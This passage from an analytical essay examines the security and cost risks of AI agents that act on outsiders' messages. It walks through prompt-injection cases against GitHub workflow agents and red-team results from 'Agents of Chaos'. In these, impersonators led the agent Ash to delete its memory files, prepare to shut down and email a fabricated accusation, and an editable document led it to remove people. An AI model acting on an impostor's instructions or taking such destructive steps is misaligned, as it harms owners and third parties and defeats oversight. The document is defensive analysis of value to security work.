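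RyotaK found two other weaknesses that didn't depend on bot names. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start it, a setting Anthropic's documentation called risky, and many projects had copied the example. He also found that someone who could edit an issue but not start the agent could change a trusted person's issue after it had started a run and before Claude read it. The run would still pass the permission check and be logged under the trusted person's name, even though someone else had changed the text.

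Microsoft showed that limits on one tool may not cover the others. In workflows that outsiders could start, Anthropic automatically removed secrets from the environment in which Claude ran shell commands. The file-reading tool lacked this protection, and Microsoft's researchers used it to extract a key in a laboratory test. They reported this on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files on May 5. Microsoft recommends that no workflow combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Cline's workflow and the vulnerable set-ups in the later two cases combined all three.

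Bots can also be senders. According to The Hacker News, an autonomous bot called HackerBot-Claw searched in late February 2026 for badly configured workflows at Microsoft, the monitoring company Datadog and other organisations. When it tried to mislead a Claude-based reviewer through a doctored configuration file, Claude recognised the attempt and refused. Neither side needs a person present during such an exchange, because the maintainers who set up the reviewer and whoever set up the bot made their choices earlier.

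In June, GitHub (2026) announced rules that let administrators decide which accounts and events may start workflows. Administrators can specify individual users, roles, GitHub Apps, Copilot and Dependabot, so they can admit one App without admitting every account that has a similar name.

### Did the maintainers originate these runs?

Cline is the strongest case for saying that maintainers originate the runs that outsiders trigger. Its maintainers picked the event, opened the workflow to every GitHub user instead of keeping the stricter default, and gave the agent a shell. When they deleted the workflow, issues could no longer start runs. Because they had set up the agent to start when a stranger opened an issue, it seems fair to say that they originated the triage runs as a type, including the runs that an attacker started. But they had chosen to have issues analysed and sorted, which doesn't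 include planting files for the release workflow, so they didn't originate what the attacker got the agent to do.

Projects hit by the bot-name flaw would have a better defence. Their maintainers had accepted a rule that only people with write access could start the agent, and the rule failed in software that Anthropic wrote. The maintainers did set up the agent, and an outsider could not have got in without it, but that doesn't mean they invited someone who used the flaw to get around the rule.

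Copilot follows a third pattern, in which a person on the project starts the run, and decides when it happens, by assigning the issue to Copilot. The outsider contributes only the issue's text, but that may be the more important contribution if it leads the agent to leak a key.

GitHub faced a similar question years before these agents arrived, when outsiders were abusing workflows through pull requests. GitHub (2021) decided to penalize the account that hosted the fork instead of the project that received the pull request, so that maintainers wouldn't lose their accounts over other people's abuse. It treated the outsider as the author of the run even though the maintainer had enabled Actions. This precedent is limited because it concerned penalties, and because with a fork the outsider supplies the code and often the workflow file too. An issue's author supplies only text, which the maintainers'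 agent turns into commands, so the maintainers bear a larger share of the responsibility.

Cline's share of the responsibility also grew during the 39 days after Khan's private report, when only its maintainers could switch the workflow off. Their failure to act counts because protecting the publishing credentials was their job. The delay makes Cline answerable for leaving the agent open to strangers, but the commands were still the attacker's.

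Many maintainers let strangers start agent runs by copying Anthropic's example workflow. The maintainers granted this power, since the keys and the repository are theirs, but Anthropic wrote the line that admitted strangers, and some maintainers may never have read it. Both supplied part of what Dretske calls the structuring cause. A maintainer could stop the runs in one repository by deleting the workflow, but correcting the example would change what later projects copy.

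## How the number of messages controls workload and spending

The attackers in the GitHub cases had to write text that would mislead an agent, but a sender can run up a deployer's costs without misleading it. Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop pays $0.10 for each run and receives 50 emails a day, so the agent costs him $5 a day. One morning 20,000 extra emails arrive, each asking whether the shop sells blue teapots. The agent follows his instructions and answers them all correctly. He pays $2,005 for that day, more than the agent normally costs him in a year.

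Whoever sent the 20,000 emails had little influence over what any one reply said, but they decided when each of 20,000 runs started, at almost no cost to themselves.

Processing the flood also takes time. If a run lasts a minute and the agent handles one email at a time, 20,050 runs take nearly fourteen days, and a customer with a cracked teapot has to wait behind the flood emails. A platform that handles many runs at once shortens the wait, but the charges build up faster. If the agent also passes one flood email in a hundred to the owner as doubtful, and he spends two minutes on each, he loses almost seven hours.

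### What one run costs

Spending is the number of runs multiplied by the cost per run. Senders largely control the number of runs, while the cost per run depends on the platform's prices, the deployer's choice of model and tools, and to some extent the message.

Microsoft charges for Copilot Studio agents in Copilot Credits. Its August licensing guide (Microsoft, 2026) sets the pay-as-you-go price at $0.01 per credit, and monthly packs of 25,000 credits cost $200, or $0.008 per credit. As of March 2026, Microsoft's listed billing rates were two credits for a generated answer and five for an agent action. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent starts whenever an order arrives and makes four calls, to check stock, look up shipping times, approve the order and email the customer. Microsoft counts this as 20 credits, or $0.20, but it also classes triggers as agent actions, so the true figure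 may be 25. A model that reasons at length before it answers adds ten credits per response.

The deployer pays even when the agent does nothing useful. Microsoft counts the payload itself as a billable message. If the shop's agent ran on Copilot Studio, read each of the 20,000 emails and correctly ignored it, the triggers alone would cost about $1,000 at five credits each. An instruction to ignore spam would not avoid this charge, because the model has to receive the email before it can apply the instruction.

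Who starts the run also affects the price. An employee with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence can question an agent in Teams without using credits, within fair-use limits, but Microsoft charges credits when the agent runs autonomously, such as when an incoming email triggers it.

Since June 1, 2026, GitHub (2026) has instead billed Copilot by tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A long issue therefore costs more than a short one, and an issue that leads the agent to open forty files costs even more. GitHub (2026) also announced that each Copilot code review would use Actions minutes, so the customer pays for both the model and the machine it works on.

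Under token billing, a long email thread becomes expensive if the agent rereads all of it for each new message. If each email and its reply add 500 tokens, the agent will have read about 2.5 million tokens after 100 exchanges, compared with 50,000 if it had read each exchange once. Platforms can reduce the cost by charging less for text the model has recently read, but each new run still costs more as the thread grows.

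### Who pays, and what happens at the limit

Senders don't pay for the runs they start, and the person who does pay may not have expected to. GitHub bills each run of a Copilot automation to the user who created the automation, even if a colleague's issue started the run. By default, GitHub ignores people without write access. It introduced this default to reduce prompt injection, but the default also keeps strangers from spending that user's money.

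Claude Code has a similar feature called routines, which start on a schedule or in response to events such as a new pull request. Each matching event starts a separate session, so two updates to one pull request cause two runs. The runs draw on the same subscription allowance as the developer's own work with Claude, so a busy week of outside contributions could use up the allowance the developer needed. Anthropic limits how many GitHub events can start runs in an hour and drops the rest. It also limits runs per day and rejects any further runs unless the organisation has agreed to pay for extra usage.

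Microsoft's customers can pay as they go or buy credits in advance. Microsoft's licensing guide says pay-as-you-go customers will have "no interruptions due to overages", which helps a shop during a genuine rush but can leave it with a large bill after a flood of messages. If customers prepay, Microsoft disables their agents once use reaches 125% of the credits they bought. Ongoing conversations can finish, but Microsoft rejects later attempts to start the agents until the customer adds capacity or a new month begins.

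Suppose the shop has one pack of 25,000 credits and each run uses ten, so a normal month of 1,500 runs uses 15,000. If the flood comes on the first of the month, the agent stops after about 3,125 runs, and customers who write later that month get no answer unless the owner buys more credits. The owner's other agents stop too if they draw on the same credits. Administrators can keep those agents running by reserving credits for a particular environment, which is a separate workspace within the company's account. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Copilot Studio billing and licensing*, the restrictions apply only to environments that have exceeded their limits.

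### A large bill without an attacker

Popularity can produce a large bill even when no one intends harm. The largest documented example from 2026 is OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, published a screenshot showing $1,305,088.81 of OpenAI usage in 30 days, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. A team of three operated about 100 coding agents, which made 7.6 million requests to the model and used 603 billion tokens. OpenAI, which employs Steinberger, covered the cost.

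The agents review pull requests, find duplicate issues and write fixes, so part of their work grows with the number of contributors. But they also scan the team's own changes for security flaws, monitor performance and sometimes attend meetings. The published total doesn't separate these tasks, so nobody can tell how much of it outsiders caused. The cost was also unusually high because the team used a faster, more expensive mode. Steinberger estimated that the same work would have cost around $300,000 without it.

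He described the spending as research into how people would develop software if tokens cost nothing, and he wasn't trying to save money. A volunteer project with as many contributors but no sponsor would have to choose which pull requests its agents review.

The kitchenware shop could also cause a flood by accident. If the owner emails a special offer to 2,000 past customers and 5% of them are on holiday, 100 out-of-office notices come back and start 100 runs, twice the usual number for a day. The agent may then reply to the notices.

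### When replies cause more runs

Even in normal use, the agent creates some of its own work. It answers a customer, the customer writes back, and the new email starts another run. Let *r* be the average number of further triggering messages that each run causes. (This *r* is unrelated to the one that stood for chance in the earlier formula.) One message causes one run, then on average *r* more, then *r*<sup>2</sup>, and so on. If *r* is below 1, these add up to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) runs. If people send *M* messages that are not replies to the agent, and each run costs *c*, the total cost averages *Mc*/(1 − *r*).

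Suppose 40 of the shop's 50 daily emails open a new conversation and the other ten are replies to the agent. Then *r* is 0.2, and the number of runs is 40/(1 − 0.2) = 50. If the owner tells the agent to end every email with "Can I help with anything else?" and half of the recipients answer, *r* rises to 0.5 and the same 40 customers cause 80 runs. The deployer therefore also influences the number of runs, and one sentence in the instructions can raise the bill by 60%.

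When *r* reaches 1, the sum has no limit. This can happen when a program also answers every email sent to the customer's address. If a full exchange takes one minute, a single email leads to 1,440 runs and costs the shop $144 each day until somebody notices. The problem may not show at first in an average for the whole inbox, because *r* may be close to 0.2 across all customers while it is exactly 1 in one thread, so it makes sense to measure each thread separately.

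If each run triggers more than one further run on average, the number of runs grows each round. If each run writes to three addresses and all three reply automatically, one email leads to 3 further runs, then 9, then 27, and 59,049 in the tenth round.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether someone without authority over their agents could start such a loop. They had the idea after an apparent accident, when two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly and the alarmed owner took one of them, Flux, offline. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. In the formula, *r* was below 1 and *M* kept rising. An owner who sees only a long conversation between two agents can't tell whether it is sustaining itself or a person keeps prompting it without a record of what triggered each message.

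The team then made four deliberate attempts over Discord. In the first, a researcher asked the agent Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. In the second, the researcher asked Ash to monitor a file that each check would modify. Ash set up two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. The third attempt was a conversation between Ash and Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, but the conversation ended after about six minutes.

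In the fourth attempt, the researcher told each agent to reply to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux scheduled a recurring task to check for new messages from Ash.

At the average price in Steinberger's bill, about $2.16 per million tokens, the loop's 60,000 tokens would have cost about 13 cents. This is a rough estimate because the agents ran on a different model, and the cost was higher if the token count omits the instruction files they reread at every turn. The case is good evidence that a stranger can set off work with no planned end, but it is only weak evidence that such work is expensive. A loop's cost depends on its speed as well as its duration, and these agents used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day.

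The scripts from the second attempt may be the more worrying result, because they used the owner's server without any further messages. A limit on incoming messages would not have stopped them, since one request from the researcher was enough to create them.

### Rules for automatic email replies

Email programs caused loops long before language models existed. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), which the internet's standards body published as RFC 3834, sets out rules for programs such as out-of-office responders. Moore distinguishes an ordinary mail loop (*r* = 1), in which two programs keep answering each other, from "sorcerer's apprentice mode" (*r* > 1), in which each message produces several more.

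Most of Moore's rules work by lowering *r*:

- A program should mark its replies with a header, a line of technical information that mail software can read, which identifies them as automatic. It should not reply to messages that carry such a mark. If both programs obey, the exchange ends after one reply.
- A program should send each reply to only one address, which keeps one message from producing several.
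- A program that tells people its owner is away should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the default. Even if the other program ignores the rules, the loop slows to one message a week.
- A program may send its reply with an empty return address, so that other automatic systems have nowhere to send an answer.

Moore also covers software that reads a message, classifies it and replies accordingly, which is close to what the dealership's agent does. His rules would need some changes for an agent, though. The seven-day rule suits an out-of-office notice, which gives the same information each time, but a customer who asks about delivery on Monday and reports a cracked lid on Thursday needs two different answers.

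The rule about automatic messages fits better. The shop may still want its agent to act on some of these messages, such as a courier's notice that a parcel is lost. Moore's rule only covers replies, so the agent could refund the order and email the customer without answering the courier's system.

A deployer who wants his agent to negotiate with another company's agent can't forbid it to reply to machines. Moore requires a program to prevent loops if it asks other programs for replies, but doesn't prescribe a method. The simplest method is to count the exchanges in each thread and pass the thread to a person after, say, ten. Checking for repeated text would not be enough, because a language model rewords its reply each time, and the conversation between Ash and Flux changed subject.

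Moore admits that his rules can't prevent every attack, largely because people can easily forge an email's return address. If the sender of the 20,000 emails used somebody else's address, the shop's agent would send 20,000 replies about blue teapots to a person who never wrote to the shop, and the shop's owner would pay for the runs. Moore advises services not to send large replies unless they know that the owner of the address authorised the request. His rules cover only email, and he notes that he had not considered instant messaging, the kind of channel on which the nine-day loop took place.

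### Running out of storage

Besides running up model fees, a sender can take up storage and overload a mail server. In another case, one of the researchers asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent began keeping a file about her, which grew with every interaction. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, until the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped working.

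About 100 megabytes is very little by current standards, so the server probably had a tight storage limit, and the same emails would have filled it even without an agent reading them. But the agents contributed by taking on the storage burden without notifying the owner, according to Shapira and colleagues. A human assistant who saw the mailbox filling up would probably have mentioned it.

The file about the researcher is more specific to agents. The owner never asked for it, it takes up his storage, and if an agent rereads it in every run, each new message makes later ones more expensive to handle. He could set a maximum size for the file, or let the agent keep such notes only about people he has approved.

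### Caps, quotas, queues and screening

The obvious defence against a flood is a cap on daily runs. If the shop's owner allows 200 runs a day, four times his normal traffic, he never pays more than $20 a day. But on the day of the flood the agent has 20,050 emails to choose from, and only 50 are from customers. If it picks 200 at random, each email has about a 1% chance of being answered, so the agent would answer an average of 0.5 customer emails. On about 61% of such days it would answer none. The cap limits spending, but a sender who wanted to stop the shop from helping its customers could still do so by sending enough emails.

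The length of the period a cap covers also matters. A cap of eight runs an hour allows nearly as many runs as one of 200 a day, but if a flood arrives within one hour, the hourly cap blocks customers only during that hour. A sender can defeat this protection by spreading the flood evenly over the day. A short period also makes it harder to serve a genuine rush, such as the evening after a special offer.

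A quota limits runs per sender instead. With a quota of three runs a day for each address, a flood from one address causes only three runs, and all 50 customers still get their answers if none of them writes more than three times. The quota does nothing against a flood from 20,000 addresses. It therefore works best where new identities are expensive or hard to get, unlike email addresses. It can also hurt honest senders who share an address, such as the purchasing department of a restaurant chain.

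The owner could have the agent answer trusted senders first. Suppose 45 of the 50 honest emails come from addresses in his order records. Under the same cap of 200, the agent answers those 45 and then picks 155 of the remaining 20,005 at random, so each of the five new customers has less than a 1% chance of an answer. Moore allows the strictest version of this rule, in which a program replies only to known senders, but a shop that wants new customers can't go that far. A sender who knows a customer's email address might also forge it to get priority.

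Cheap screening puts a simple filter or a small model in front of the agent. Suppose screening costs $0.001 per email, lets through 1% of the flood and wrongly rejects one honest email in fifty. The owner then pays about $20 for screening and $25 for 249 runs, and 49 customers get answers. If he adds the cap of 200 behind the filter, he saves another $5 but only about 39 customers get answers, which is still far more than with the cap alone. The table compares these results with those of the other measures.

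| Measure on the day of the flood | Runs | Cost | Honest emails answered, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20,050 | $2,005 | 50, perhaps after a long wait |
| Cap of 200, chosen at random | 200 | $20 | 0.5 on average |
| Three runs per address, flood from one address | 53 | $5.30 | 50 |
| Three runs per address, flood from 20,000 addresses | 20,050 | $2,005 | 50, perhaps after a long wait |
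| Cap of 200, known customers first | 200 | $20 | About 45 |
| Cheap screening | 249 | $45 | 49 |
| Cheap screening, then a cap of 200 | 200 | $40 | About 39 |
| Limit of ten exchanges per thread | 20,050 | $2,005 | 50, perhaps after a long wait |

The figures for screening are the least certain because they depend on how much of the flood the filter catches. A sender who writes emails that resemble genuine complaints could get half of them through, and the owner would then pay for about 10,000 runs, or $1,000. The filter also makes mistakes on ordinary days. Rejecting one honest email in fifty means turning away one customer every day, so somebody should check the rejected messages from time to time. The filter saves money only if it runs before the platform starts charging, which in Copilot Studio means putting it in the trigger's conditions instead of the agent's instructions.

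A limit on exchanges per thread doesn't help against this flood, because each email opens a new thread. But it would stop the automatic correspondent after ten runs, at a total cost of $1 instead of $144 a day. The daily cap would also limit that loop, to $20 a day, but the loop would compete with customers for the day's 200 runs.

Even a crude cap does less damage if the skipped emails stay in the mailbox. The owner can search them for order numbers that match his records and answer those customers himself, without starting a run.

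## Matching an agent's permissions to its sender

A shop that answers known customers first uses the sender's identity only to decide which emails get a run. Several proposals would also use it to decide what the agent may do in that run. The kitchenware shop's agent could then refund any order for the owner, only a customer's own order for that customer, and nothing for a stranger. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) proposes that access checks consider the requester's identity and relationships, not just a role such as manager or colleague. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates the power to deliver a message to an agent from the power to authorize an action. Anyone can deliver a message to an inbox that accepts all mail, but the deployer still has to decide what the agent may do for each sender.

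### What a deployer can check about a sender

An email usually shows a display name and an address. The display name is free text, so anyone can write under the name of the shop's owner. The address alone is hardly better, because it is easy to forge. Mail systems therefore use three further checks, which all concern the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. SPF looks at a technical return address that readers don't normally see.
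- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature that covers the text and some of the headers. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed those parts since the domain signed them.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these results to the address that readers do see. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the visible one. The domain's owner also publishes what receivers should do with failures, which may be nothing.

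A pass shows that the domain in the visible address authorized the message. If the address belongs to a large provider such as Gmail, the shop relies on the provider to stop one account holder from writing as another. The checks don't cover the display name, and a swindler who registers a domain one letter away from a supplier's can pass all three. A failure doesn't prove forgery, since mailing lists often break the signature by altering messages.

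Matching permissions to a sender is easier on chat and code platforms because people log in before they write. Discord gives each account a user ID that stays the same even if the display name changes. GitHub also reports how each author relates to a project, for example whether they are a member or have never contributed.

### The owner's name and the owner's account

In the eighth case in *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash had access to this kind of reliable identifier but used it only some of the time. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match and refused again.

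Then the researcher, still using the name "Chris", opened a new private channel with Ash, where it had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash inferred who was writing mainly from the display name and the tone. It began preparing to shut itself down on request, and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of past interactions. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. Several researchers had already tried to pass as the owner and failed. After the two-week study, one of them used the same trick to make Ash email a fabricated accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list.

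Discord supplied a correct user ID in both channels, so the failure was in how Ash used it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, which would carry over to new channels, though they note that this works only on platforms with a stable ID. The model would also still have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's. It is safer for ordinary software to make that comparison and set the permissions before the run begins, so that no wording in the message can change them.

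In the fifteenth case, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the email as an attempt at manipulation. To make sure, they messaged Andy's Discord account, one of the two said to be taken over, and accepted the reply, "I am still me, your creator," as proof that Andy still controlled it.

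A thief in control of the account would have given the same answer, so it proved nothing. If the agents thought there was a 5% chance of a theft before they asked, they should have still thought it was about 5% afterwards. The two agents also reassured each other, but both were relying on the same account, so their agreement added no evidence. Their conclusion was right because the email was a test, but they would have reached the same one if the theft had been real.

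When the researcher offered a photograph or answers to personal questions, Doug refused because the sender controlled that evidence. Shapira and colleagues consider this reasoning sound but point out that an owner who really has lost the accounts would have no way to regain control of the agent. The owner needs a way to stop the agent without convincing it of his identity. For example, he could keep a separate login to the service that hosts the agent and use it to pause the agent or disconnect its tools.

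### A rule for each run

Once the deployer knows who sent a message, the proposal comes down to one rule. The agent's permissions in a run are those the deployer has granted it, limited to those the sender is entitled to call on, and lowered to the level of the least trusted text the agent has read. In symbols, the permitted actions are

*D* ∩ *E*(*s*) ∩ *C*(*l*)

where *D* is the set of actions the deployer has granted, *E*(*s*) is the set that the sender *s* may call on, *l* is the lowest trust level among the texts in the run, and *C*(*l*) is the set of actions the deployer allows at that level. The sign ∩ means that an action has to belong to all three sets.

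A sender may be entitled to call on the agent for something the sender can't do directly. The customer with the teapot, for example, can't issue refunds but may call on the agent for one. *E*(*s*) can also include things outside *D*. If the shop owes a customer $140 for a phone order, she is entitled to the money, but she can't get the full amount through an agent that can refund at most $100.

The shop's owner might choose four trust levels:

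| Least trusted text in the run | Kinds of action still allowed, *C*(*l*) |
|---|---|
| The owner's message or the shop's own records | Everything he has granted |
| An employee's message | Look up orders, make goodwill refunds, write to customers |
| A message from an address in the order records | Look up orders, refund within the written policy, reply |
| Any other message | Answer from the price list and the frequently asked questions, pass the message to the owner |

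*E*(*s*) then determines which orders these actions may apply to: all of them for the owner and his employee, only her own for a customer, and none for a stranger.

The customer with the teapot writes from the address on her order, and the email passes the checks. The agent may look up that order and refund it in full if it arrived within the past thirty days. She has only one recent order, so her message can lead to only two financial outcomes, a $38 refund or no refund. Under the written policy alone, it could lead to 151.

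The rule also deals with two earlier failures. Software can read the frying pan's delivery date and reject the refund, however the model interprets the customer's instruction, though it still can't check whether a lid is cracked. A customer who mistypes her order number gets an error instead of a stranger's address because she isn't allowed to ask about that order, so the agent can't act as a confused deputy for her.

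### The least trusted text

The clause about trust comes from computer security research of the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had developed a formal model for protecting military secrets, in which a program that reads secret files may not write to less secret ones. Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation reversed the model's rules to protect integrity, or keep unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself.

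Biba also described a milder "low-water mark" policy. A program may read anything, but its own level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and from then on it can write only at that level or below. This suits an agent that handles an inbox, since it has to read what strangers write.

The trust clause matters most when a trusted person passes on someone else's words. Suppose a stranger emails the employee who packs the shop's parcels, asks for a $90 refund on order 1482 and says the owner has already agreed. The employee forwards the email to the agent, writing "Can you deal with this?" The sender of the run is now the employee, who is allowed to use goodwill refunds for any order, so without the clause the agent could pay the $90. Under the clause, the stranger's text lowers the permissions of the whole run, and the agent can only answer general questions or pass the matter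 to the owner.

Email authentication shows where a message came from, but not who wrote each sentence in it. When the employee forwards the email, the shop's mail system sends a new message, and its signature covers the stranger's paragraphs as well as the employee's.

The clause can also block a legitimate action. If the employee writes "She's right, please refund order 1482", the decision is theirs to make, but the agent still can't issue the refund because it has also read the stranger's text. The employee can get around this by entering the order number in a form that contains nothing else. Alternatively, the deployer can separate planning from data processing, as in CaMeL, a system described in Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against policies before a tool runs. The planning part could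 read only the employee's sentence and decide to refund order 1482, and nothing in the forwarded text could add a step. This helps much less with "Can you deal with this?", because the employee has left the decision to whatever the stranger wrote.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps the agent choose within its permissions and information that would widen them. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a summary to a partner organisation's contact. The agent may use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, that would add a new recipient, and only somebody with the authority to permit this can approve it. They add that restricting the form of an answer doesn't solve this, because a source that can reply only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft is approved for release supplies very little information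 but may still determine whether confidential data leaves the company.

Text can also lose its origin between runs. In another case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and he later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash then emailed another agent to try to make it shut down, and removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. The memory file looked like Ash's own, but it linked to a document partly written by an outsider. Under the rule, a document has the trust level of the least trusted person who can edit it, and an agent's notes have the trust level of the run that produced them.

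Biba's approach doesn't protect secrets. Suppose the agent looks up several customers' orders on the employee's authority, then opens the stranger's email. Its permissions drop, but the orders are still in the model's context, and a reply could disclose them. The deployer also needs a rule that limits whom the agent may write to based on what it has already read.

### Limits that hold until the money moves

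A deployer can write a permission correctly, but its limits can still be lost before it reaches the service that acts on it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a policy that allows one summary to go to one person. The system turns this policy into a credential for sending mail in general, so the mail service checks the credential properly and still lets the agent write to anybody. The shop has the same problem if *E*(*s*) covers one order but the payment software checks only whether the account may issue refunds. The owner then needs a small program between the agent and the payment software that rejects requests for any order except the one this run concerns.

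A limit on one run may not hold across several. If the customer with the teapot sends two emails within a minute, they start two runs, each allowed to refund the order once. A system that checks each run separately may allow both refunds. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving the permitted amount in a single step before acting, so that nothing is left for the second run. If the payment service doesn't respond in time, the system should keep the reservation until it learns whether the payment went through. Withdrawing the permission in the meantime stops a second attempt but doesn't cancel the original request.

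How an agent does a task also affects how much permission it needs. To answer a customer's question about a late parcel, it could search all orders for her surname, or ask her for the order number and open one record. Zhou and Zhang suggest looking for a plan that gives an adequate result within the permissions already available, and asking for more only if there is none. Otherwise, if the agent happens to propose the wide search, access to every order will look necessary.

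### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) opened as a public preview in June, applies much of this rule to software projects. A maintainer writes instructions in ordinary language, and the system turns them into a GitHub Actions workflow that runs a coding agent. Separate settings control who can start a run, whose text the agent reads, and what changes the run can make. These settings correspond closely to timing, content and authorization.

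By default, only people with the write, maintainer or admin role can start a run, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. The check happens when the event arrives, and if it fails, GitHub cancels the run with a warning. People with the triage role, which GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* recommends for those who manage issues without changing code, can't start the agent unless the maintainer adds that role. Pull requests from forks don't start it either. A maintainer can let anyone start a run with one setting, which GitHub calls high-risk in public repositories. GitHub's *Frontmatter* also lists settings that let specific bots start runs and cap how much each person's runs may consume in a day.

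GitHub assigns each issue, comment and pull request one of five trust levels. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the level depends on the author's relationship to the project and on whether a maintainer has endorsed the item. Maintainers set a minimum level, and the software removes anything below it from the agent's GitHub search results before the model receives them.

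| Level | Text that qualifies | Work GitHub suggests for agents with this minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Changes by any author that are now in the project's main code | Reviewing and restructuring code |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators, pull requests that don't come from forks, recognised bots, everything in a private repository | Updating documentation, and most other work |
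| Unapproved | Text by past contributors and people making their first contribution to the project | Sorting issues from the community |
| None | Text by people new to GitHub or without any connection to the project | Detecting spam, without applying the results directly |
| Blocked | Text by accounts the maintainers have listed | The agent never receives it |

Public repositories use "approved" unless the maintainer chooses otherwise, and private ones have no filter by default. Maintainers can also change the level of a single item. According to GitHub, the software applies the first of these rules that fits:

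1. An item by a blocked author stays blocked.
2. An item with a refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", drops to "none".
3. An item by an author on the maintainers' trusted list rises to "approved".
4. An item with an approval label, such as "human-reviewed", also rises to "approved".
5. Any other item keeps its original level.

The approval label works like the employee's form in the shop, since a person takes responsibility for a stranger's text. But these rules contain no check on who attached the label. If a maintainer lets one agent label incoming issues and uses labels to approve text for another agent, an outsider might persuade the first agent to add the approval label to the outsider's issue. The maintainer should leave approval labels off the list of labels the first agent can use.

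The rule for private repositories has a similar weakness. If a company copies its customers' support tickets into one, they all count as "approved", even though strangers wrote them.

This filter is Biba's strict policy, under which the agent reads nothing less trusted than itself. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) applies the same principle to the caches that agents keep between runs. Each trust level has a separate store, so a run that has read strangers' text can't plant files for a more trusted run, as Cline's attacker could have done. Biba's model bans such writing up. GitHub calls it a "write-up" violation of the Bell-LaPadula model, but that model permits writing up because it protects only secrecy.

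The agent runs with read-only access, so to add a label or open a pull request, it submits a request to a separate program that records it. After the agent has finished, other software checks the recorded requests. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the maintainer decides beforehand which kinds of change a workflow may request and how many, for example at most three pull requests per run. The checks enforce these limits and remove secrets and unwanted links. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining requests.

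By default, some of these changes can affect only the issue or pull request that started the run. The agent can choose another target only if the maintainer has allowed any target. Under the default, an outsider's issue can lead to a label on that issue but not on any other, just as the shop's customer can get a refund only on her own order.

GitHub's *Example* shows how the settings work together. An agent called Repo Assist runs on every new issue and pull request, reads text down to the "unapproved" level, and may only classify and comment. If an outsider's text leads it to ask to open a pull request, the software refuses because the maintainer did not list pull requests among the agent's allowed changes. Agents that do change code read only approved or merged text. This applies the low-water mark, except that the maintainer fixes the levels when writing the workflows, so they don't fall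 during a run.

Contrary to GitHub's claim, Repo Assist doesn't see all incoming content from untrusted users. By GitHub's own definitions, people with no connection to the project rank below "unapproved", so it doesn't see their content. These people would often include someone who uses the software and finds a bug but has never contributed code.

### Proposals that wait for a person

A deployer who doesn't want to sort senders into levels can let the agent read everything and do nothing without approval. Vexa, a company whose software includes agents for email, uses this approach because outsiders control what arrives in an inbox. Its agent has read-only access to the mailbox and proposes a task to record, a draft, or an email to send. A person approves or rejects each proposal, and ordinary software carries out the approved ones.

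GitHub added a similar feature for issues in July 2026. An agent can suggest a label, an assignee or closing the issue, give a reason, and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes four settings for a repository, from holding every change for review to applying nearly all of them. By default, only high-confidence changes take effect immediately.

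The two products look alike but offer different protection. If Vexa's product works as the company describes, its agent cannot send an email itself, so the approval is a real barrier. GitHub warns that its approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can make the change directly. The confidence rating doesn't add much security either, because the model rates its own confidence after reading the outsider's text, and text that misleads it about the right label may well make it confident too.

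Approving 50 proposals a day at thirty seconds each would take the shop's owner 25 minutes a day, or about 150 hours a year. That would still be faster than writing the replies himself, but customers would have to wait for his approval.

He may also stop looking carefully. If only one proposal in 200 is wrong, he will be in the habit of clicking "approve" long before it arrives. A wrong proposal may also look right, because he sees the agent's summary, which a stranger's email influenced. Requiring his approval only for refunds would help, because with perhaps three a day, he could open the order record each time and read the customer's own words.

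### Weaknesses of the rule

Matching an agent's permissions to its sender takes more than knowing who sent a message. The check in Anthropic's GitHub action treated an identity as a permission, so it let in any account with a bot's name. The shop could make a milder version of this mistake. An authenticated address shows that the email came from the account that placed the order, but the buyer's teenage son may be using that account.

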